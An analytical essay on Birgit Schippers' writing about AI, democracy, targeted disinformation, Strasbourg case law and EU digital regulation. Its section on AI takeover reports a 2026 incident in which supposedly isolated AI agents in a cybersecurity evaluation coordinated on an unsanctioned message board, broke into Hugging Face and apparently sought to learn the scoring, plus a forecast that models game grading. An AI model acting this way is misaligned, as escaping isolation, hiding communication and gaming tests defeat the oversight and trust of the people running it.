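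At the Holyrood conference on digital policing, Schippers said that she would like to see international regulation "in an ideal world". Holyrood reports that she also warned that drafters may dilute the rules to win over as many states as possible, leaving them with little effect. She did not name the Framework Convention, but it is a fair example. Even with diluted rules, the treaty was still not in force in June 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

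That month the Assembly returned to the subject and warned that regulation was failing to keep up with innovation, according to the Council of Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly warns of risks of AI* (2026). It urged states to ratify. The draft resolution Bergamini's committee had approved in May is much more specific than anything in Schippers' column. In it, the committee asks states to use antitrust law against concentrations of power, hold developers and platforms accountable for harm, and pay for civil society to take part in debates on AI. It also asks national parliaments to consider setting up permanent AI committees. In her commentary, Bergamini writes that democracy cannot survive without "some degree of shared reality", and cites a study published by the European Union for the idea. Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, however, so whether the institutions Schippers asked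 for in 2019 are created still depends on each parliament.

### Who gets to take part

Participation is one of Schippers' three values, and the hardest to turn into a procedure. In May 2022 she gave an invited talk on "the participation paradox in the politics of AI". The text of her talk is not public, but the organisers of a roundtable with the same title published its conclusions. They listed her among eight experts and warned that the conclusions do not necessarily reflect everyone's views.

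Strange, Tucker and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Participation Paradox in the Politics of AI* that AI can both reduce and widen participation. Automated systems take over decisions that people used to argue about, and most of the people affected have no part in building them. The same systems can also find patterns of discrimination in large datasets or bring in groups whom policymakers usually miss. For example, a health service might collect data during appointments from patients who never answer public consultations, provided that they know the purpose and agree. But supplying data is a limited form of participation, and the organisers complain that users function only as providers of personal data. They insist that democracy needs "friction", meaning room for open conflict between values such as freedom and justice that no system can settle by calculation.

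Strange and colleagues want the currently dominant actors to become "community connectors" who build partnerships with the public, which is hard to reconcile with Schippers' 2019 argument that outsiders should curb those actors. A company that chooses its own partners can choose those least likely to cause trouble. Public bodies have a milder version of this problem. When Bergamini prepared her 2026 report, her committee heard six outside witnesses. Four worked for AI or data companies (two for OpenAI, one for Mistral and one for Palantir), and only one represented non-governmental organisations.

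Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, argues that the demand to involve more people in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment, rests on weak grounds. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the administrative bodies that already make and apply collective decisions. This is an objection to Schippers' hope that participation will shape AI from the design stage onwards, since few people have time to take part in decisions about training data. It is a much weaker objection to her call for public institutions to oversee the companies, which is close to what Himmelreich prefers.

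Her later remarks move somewhat closer to his view. At the Holyrood conference, Schippers said it was unrealistic to expect every citizen to be fully aware of what smart technologies do, and so wanted the debate to focus on human rights as well as ethics. A right protects people even if they have never heard of the system that affects them. In 2019, however, she had included citizens among the overseers, a role that requires them to understand what they oversee. The two positions are compatible if informed groups act for everybody else, as the campaigners did in the SyRI case, but participation then means representation by NGOs and lawyers, which raises the question of whom they represent.

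Schippers returned to bias in "Just AI? Gender, Power, and Intersectional Discrimination", a chapter published in January 2025 in a collection on AI and work. Intersectional discrimination affects people through a combination of characteristics, as when software performs worse for black women than for black men or white women. Her 2019 column had singled out women of colour in the same way. The editors, Bratton and Steele, present the collection as a study of harms that AI already causes, seen through class, gender, race and ethnicity. Their description doesn't show whether Schippers still considers diversity a limited remedy.

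### The "misplaced" idea of an AI takeover

Schippers dismisses the fear of an AI takeover in one sentence near the start of the Globe Post article. She has just mentioned the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and wants to turn her readers' attention from films to Facebook. She does not argue that a takeover is impossible or even unlikely. Her judgement about where readers should direct their attention was reasonable in 2019, because no AI system of the time could have organised a takeover.

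By late 2026, some serious people shared this fear, and there was some relevant evidence for it. That November, Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that because developers reward models for high scores, the models may learn to game the grading instead of helping people.

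Something like this had already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an August 2026 report, the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

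The incident fits badly with Schippers' account of how AI becomes dangerous. She wrote that AI turns into a technology of control when it is "used badly, wrongly, or with malicious intent", which attributes the harm to a human user. In this incident, the agents coordinated against limits that people had set for them. Breaking into a website falls far short of taking over the world, and Christiano's three years are a forecast, but anyone who now calls the takeover idea misplaced needs an argument that Schippers did not need in 2019.

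Her remedy holds up better than her dismissal, because the case for outside inspection is stronger if companies cannot reliably control their own systems. METR's investigation is an example of such inspection. METR is AI-literate, but it is a private organisation that answers to no electorate, so it meets only half of Schippers' description. The Council of Europe's parliamentarians have begun to address present harms and superhuman AI together. Bergamini calls rule by a superhuman AI "currently just a hypothesis" and spends most of her report on present harms, yet her committee's draft asks states to consider a moratorium on developing such a system.

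Schippers does not appear to have returned to the question of AI takeover or loss of control. The University of Strathclyde lists no publications or talks by her with titles on either subject. Her November 2023 talk was titled "Can democracy survive AI?", and her April 2026 keynote was about digital human rights. *The Authors of 'Artificial Intelligence and Work' on Future Risk* (Social Science Space, December 2024), by the editors of the collection that contains "Just AI?", takes much the same approach as Schippers did in 2019. It begins with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about machines more intelligent than people, then turns to the harms that workers and society already face.

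## Targeted disinformation and the limits of human rights law

Schippers has written more about disinformation aimed at selected voters than about any other present harm. In September 2021 she gave an invited talk titled "Algorithmic inferences, disinformation and democratic harms", and a year later she published a chapter on disinformation with four co-authors. In October 2025 she published her own chapter, *Online Disinformation, Microtargeting, and Freedom of Expression*, in which she argues that human rights law can do little about targeted disinformation and that protection has moved to European Union laws on data, platforms, AI and political advertising.

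### From removing posts to regulating their delivery

Powell, Schippers and colleagues (2022), in *Disinformation*, define disinformation broadly enough to include true information shared to cause harm. They point out that a newspaper report and a post from a conspiracy site look nearly identical on social media, so people rely on friends and relatives to tell them what to trust. In South Africa, accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers wrote two-thirds of the content with anti-vaccination hashtags. Rules on advertising do little about falsehoods that spread this way.

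They propose severe remedies. They want the law to make platforms ensure the validity of what users share as quickly as possible, and they want independent expert units to find disinformation and get it taken down. They also propose criminal prosecution where disinformation "caused particular harm or posed a particular threat". Yet they warn that governments lie too, citing a Brazilian ministry's video against masks during the pandemic. They would therefore keep the expert units outside the state, although prosecutors would still work for the state.

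Writing alone in 2025, Schippers is warier of controlling content. She calls automated moderation a blunt instrument that can't reliably tell satire from harmful deception, and looks instead for ways to regulate how messages reach people. She may have changed her mind, or the earlier remedies may owe more to her co-authors.

### Does freedom of expression cover a lie?

Schippers starts from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights held that freedom of expression extends to ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". The court later gave political speech the strongest protection, especially before elections. Schippers infers that Article 10 may protect disinformation too, in which case a state must show that suppressing it is lawful, necessary and proportionate.

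*Handyside* is weak support for this inference. It concerned a book for schoolchildren that included frank advice about sex, and the publisher lost. Its famous passage defends unpopular ideas, whereas disinformation usually consists of false statements of fact, and a right to shock the public does not obviously include a right to make false claims, such as inventing a hospital closure. In *Lingens v. Austria* (1986), which Schippers also cites, the judges distinguished facts, which people can prove, from value judgements, which they can't.

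*Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), which she does not discuss, supports her argument better. Salov had handed out copies of a forged newspaper that falsely reported a presidential candidate's death. The court found that Ukraine had violated his freedom of expression, and said that Article 10 does not in itself prohibit people from passing on information they strongly suspect is untrue. But Salov had not written the story, and the Ukrainian courts had not shown that he meant to deceive anyone, so people who invent a story to mislead voters have a much weaker case.

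In *Safeguarding freedom of expression amidst disinformation on online platforms*, Pentney and Muller reach a similar position to Schippers. They think traditional readings of Article 10 protect disinformation, but that the public's right to be informed leaves states some room to act. Schippers's cautious conclusion that disinformation "may" be protected is therefore reasonable.

### What targeting adds

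Schippers accepts that disinformation can spread without microtargeting and that microtargeting can be useful. Health campaigners have used it to send skin cancer warnings to young women who use sunbeds, and parties might use it to reach people who have given up on politics. She objects to combining disinformation with microtargeting. To target a false message well, a campaign has to collect and analyse personal data, which threatens privacy. It can then use the message to discourage selected people from voting, or to inflame a divisive issue in a few places where the vote is close.

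Schippers takes her most distinctive argument from the media law scholar Judit Bayer, who describes a "double harm" in which targeting affects both the people who receive a message and those who don't. If a campaign shows a false claim to 5,000 voters, the journalists and opponents best placed to rebut it may never see it. Schippers connects this to Arendt's idea of a shared world, which is also the subject of her 2019 column.

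Bayer goes further and calls the exclusion of everyone else a potential "mass violation of human rights". Strasbourg law does not support this. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), the court said the right to receive information basically stops a government from blocking what others are willing to tell a person. A party that chooses not to advertise to someone hasn't blocked anything. The damage to public debate may be real, but a claim under Article 10 is a poor way to address it.

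### Strasbourg's ruling on election interference

Schippers cites a 2022 article for her statement that the European Court of Human Rights has no case law on disinformation. This was out of date when her chapter appeared. Three months earlier, the court had ruled in *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025) on a complaint by three people elected to Parliament in 2019. They said that the British government had neither investigated Russian interference in elections nor set up an effective defence against it.

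The applicants relied on the right to free elections in Article 3 of the Convention's first protocol, not on Article 10. The judges accepted that disinformation can seriously threaten democracy. They held that a state may have to act if a hostile state's interference creates a real risk of destroying the "very essence" of voters' rights. They acknowledged that the effect on votes is hard to measure, but said that this should not stop states from defending themselves.

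The court still ruled unanimously against the three applicants. Two parliamentary committees had investigated, and Parliament had then passed three relevant Acts. Among other measures, these Acts required online campaign material to name its promoter and created an offence of foreign interference. The court gave states wide latitude because they do not agree on which measures work. It also warned that measures against disinformation can interfere with the right to receive information.

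*Bradshaw* supports Schippers' practical conclusion, since a voter could win only by proving a very grave failure by the state. It also shows that the Convention can sometimes require a state to regulate, which complicates her picture of human rights law as mainly an obstacle to regulation. The judges said any eligible voter could in principle be a victim, given convincing evidence, but did not decide whether these applicants were.

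The ruling has two large gaps. De Naeyer (2026) explains in *The Bradshaw Show* that the protocol covers only elections to a legislature, so the court has rejected a complaint about Romania's annulled presidential election. She also notes that *Bradshaw* leaves open what happens when a country's own politicians or government spread the disinformation. In a separate opinion, Judge András Jakab listed bans on microtargeted political advertising among the measures states could consider. His opinion supports Schippers' approach of regulating delivery, but it does not bind the court.

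De Naeyer also mentions *Avagyan v. Russia*, in which the court did not object to the legality of an offence of "wilfully disseminating untrue information", but found that the Russian courts had applied it wrongly. The kind of prosecution Powell and colleagues wanted is therefore not ruled out, though its limits remain unclear.

### One advertisement under four EU laws

Schippers turns to EU regulations largely because of their horizontal effect, which lets them bind the companies that sell and deliver advertising. Suppose, for example, that Anna, the imaginary voter whom a campaign filed under "undecided, health", lives in an EU country. The campaign's consultants use AI to fake a video of the health minister announcing that her local hospital will close. They pay a large social media platform to show it to her and similar voters.

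The GDPR covers the file on Anna. Article 9 forbids organisations to process data revealing political opinions, health or other sensitive matters, unless an exception applies. Schippers finds the rule promising but thinks its exceptions weaken it. One exception allows political associations to process such data, but only about members, former members and regular contacts. Schippers does not mention these limits. Another exception covers data that people have manifestly made public. Anna has joined a group to save the hospital but has never said how she will vote. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, says that nobody should use the exceptions to legitimise inferred data.

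If "undecided" counts as a political opinion, which is arguable, the GDPR required the campaign to get Anna's explicit consent before recording it. But the GDPR does not forbid the false video.

The Digital Services Act covers the platform. Schippers says the Act mentions disinformation only in its recitals, the non-binding explanatory paragraphs at the start, and offers few effective interventions. She cites a recital for the rule against using sensitive data to target advertisements, but Article 26(3) makes that rule binding, and Powell and colleagues correctly called it a ban in 2022. The platform therefore can't use a profile of Anna's political opinions to choose the video for her, though it can still use her age or town.

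Articles 34 and 35, which are also binding, require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks that their services, including their advertising systems, pose to elections. Schippers quotes the reference to elections in Article 34 but gives the duty little weight. A voluntary code of conduct on disinformation has been part of this system since July 2025, and the European Commission can use it to judge whether platforms have done enough. *Lies, liability, and lawful content*, an article in the Common Market Law Review, also identifies several provisions of the Act that could apply to disinformation.

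She is right that the Act does not make lawful falsehoods illegal, so the platform may leave the video up. But large platforms must keep a public archive of advertisements that shows who paid for each one and whom it targeted. A journalist could find Anna's video there and rebut it. This partly addresses Bayer's second harm, but Schippers does not consider it.

The AI Act requires the campaign to disclose that the video is artificial. Schippers describes this duty as applying when text informs the public on matters of public interest, but that condition belongs to a separate rule for AI-written text. The duty to label fake images, audio and video has no such condition. Anna would learn from a label that the minister never spoke those words, but not whether the hospital is closing.

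The Act also imposes stricter requirements on AI systems intended to influence how people vote, which it classes as high-risk. Schippers values its fundamental rights impact assessments, in which an organisation examines whom a system might harm before using it. The duty to carry out these assessments falls mainly on public bodies and private firms that provide public services, so it would not normally apply to a political consultancy.

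The regulation on political advertising deals most directly with Anna's case. The campaign may use personal data to target her only if it collected the data from her and she explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. The regulation bans profiling only when it uses sensitive data, although Schippers says targeting must not involve profiling at all. With Anna's consent, the campaign could select her by age and town, but not by an inference about her vote.

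She identifies two ways around this regulation. It does not cover private messages when nobody has paid for an advertising service, so Anna's neighbour can forward the video on WhatsApp. Also, a foreign agency running a secret campaign will not ask for consent. The second problem is less serious than it looks, because the platform also has duties and is easier to fine than a troll farm abroad.

A determined campaign could therefore label the video as artificial, name itself as the sponsor and show it to everybody in town without using personal data. None of the four laws would stop it, because they mostly restrict who receives a lie and how, rather than its content, though national defamation or election law might. Schippers largely accepts this outcome, since she thinks broad controls on political content would threaten free expression.

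### What happened when the rules arrived

The advertising regulation has applied since 10 October 2025. Google and Meta had already responded by ending political advertising in the EU, and Meta also banned advertisements on social issues. Anna would no longer receive the paid video on Facebook, but a charity could also no longer pay to tell her there that the hospital really was closing.

The withdrawal did not affect unpaid posts. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated campaign on TikTok, which already banned political advertising. Schippers mentions messaging services as a gap in the law, but public posts that a platform's algorithm recommends may be a bigger gap. Only the Digital Services Act, among the four laws, deals with such recommendations as a risk to elections.

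Enforcement of that Act has been slow. In December 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over the Romanian election. It issued its first fine under the Act a year later, ordering X to pay €120 million for misleading users with its blue ticks, keeping an inadequate advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to data. None of these failings concerned the truth of a post, though the last two make it harder for outsiders to discover what other people have seen.

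Schippers ended her chapter by asking whether EU law could withstand pressure from powerful companies and governments that oppose regulation. In November 2025 the European Commission itself proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data and delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. In March 2026 the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner warned against AI deregulation and called for oversight bodies with enough money to enforce the existing digital rules (Council of Europe, 2026). These developments support Schippers' complaint about weak enforcement and make her reliance on EU law look riskier.

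### Does the case need evidence that targeting works?

Schippers concedes that there is little evidence that targeting affects elections, but replies that her case is normative. On this view, targeting can wrong people and damage public debate even if it changes no votes.

Experiments suggest that targeting helps, but less than its reputation implies. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) used machine learning to choose which policy advertisement each American participant would see. When all the messages promoted the same policy position, targeting was on average at least 70 per cent more persuasive than the alternatives. The advantage appeared mainly on one of two issues, and the researchers found no further gain from using more than one personal characteristic, so a campaign might do as well with one fact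 about Anna as with her whole file.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested messages that the AI model GPT-4 tailored to individuals using their demographic and political details. In their experiment with 8,587 participants, tailored messages shifted opinions by 4.8 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be chance.

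In a field experiment before the 2020 US election, Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements for six weeks from the feeds of randomly chosen users, in samples of about 37,000 people on Facebook and 26,000 on Instagram. They detected no effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates. The experiment could not show what would happen if the advertisements disappeared for everybody, and it mostly tested ordinary campaign material, not disinformation.

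Conversations with AI are more persuasive. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The bot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points.

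In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues, to find out what makes the models persuasive. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Personalisation added less than one percentage point. The most persuasive methods worked by filling conversations with factual claims, but they also made those claims less accurate. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, however, and many voters would not spend several minutes arguing with a party's chatbot.

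These findings don't weaken the privacy part of Schippers' reply, because Anna can object to a secret file on her politics even if it never changes her vote. But Schippers still offers no measure of how far targeting breaks up public debate, which was also missing from her 2019 column. A government that wants to restrict political speech will find it harder to prove necessity if the speech has little effect, although *Bradshaw* allows states to act before they can measure the damage.

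The chatbot experiments create a different problem for Schippers. A bot that told every voter the same persuasive falsehoods would not need personal data or a list of targets, so the rules on consent and profiling would barely affect it. The AI Act's requirements for systems designed to influence votes are better suited to this danger, but the Commission proposed delaying them, along with others.

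### The AI Act report and the 2026 talk

Schippers had already examined the Act in a ten-page report, *The European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), written with Camila Ferreira and Paula Veiga. According to its abstract, they assess how the Act protects fundamental rights, identify gaps and recommend improvements. The abstract also includes "a loss of human control and autonomy" among the increasingly prominent concerns about AI. This contrasts with the Globe Post column in which Schippers dismissed the idea of a machine takeover, although losing control can mean something much less drastic.

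Schippers is now also studying a different kind of disinformation, which casts doubt on evidence of human rights abuses. The University of Strathclyde page *Dr Birgit Schippers* lists her as principal investigator on a project, running from 2026 to 2030, about satellite images and other public data from space. Lawyers use this material to document abuses, and the project aims to develop standards that protect its value as evidence against such disinformation.

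Her 2025 chapter remains her fullest published view of what human rights law can do, since the university's listing for her October 2026 talk on the "(f)utility" of a rights-based approach has no abstract. In the chapter, she welcomes the spread of human rights protection into other areas of law but doubts that it goes far enough.
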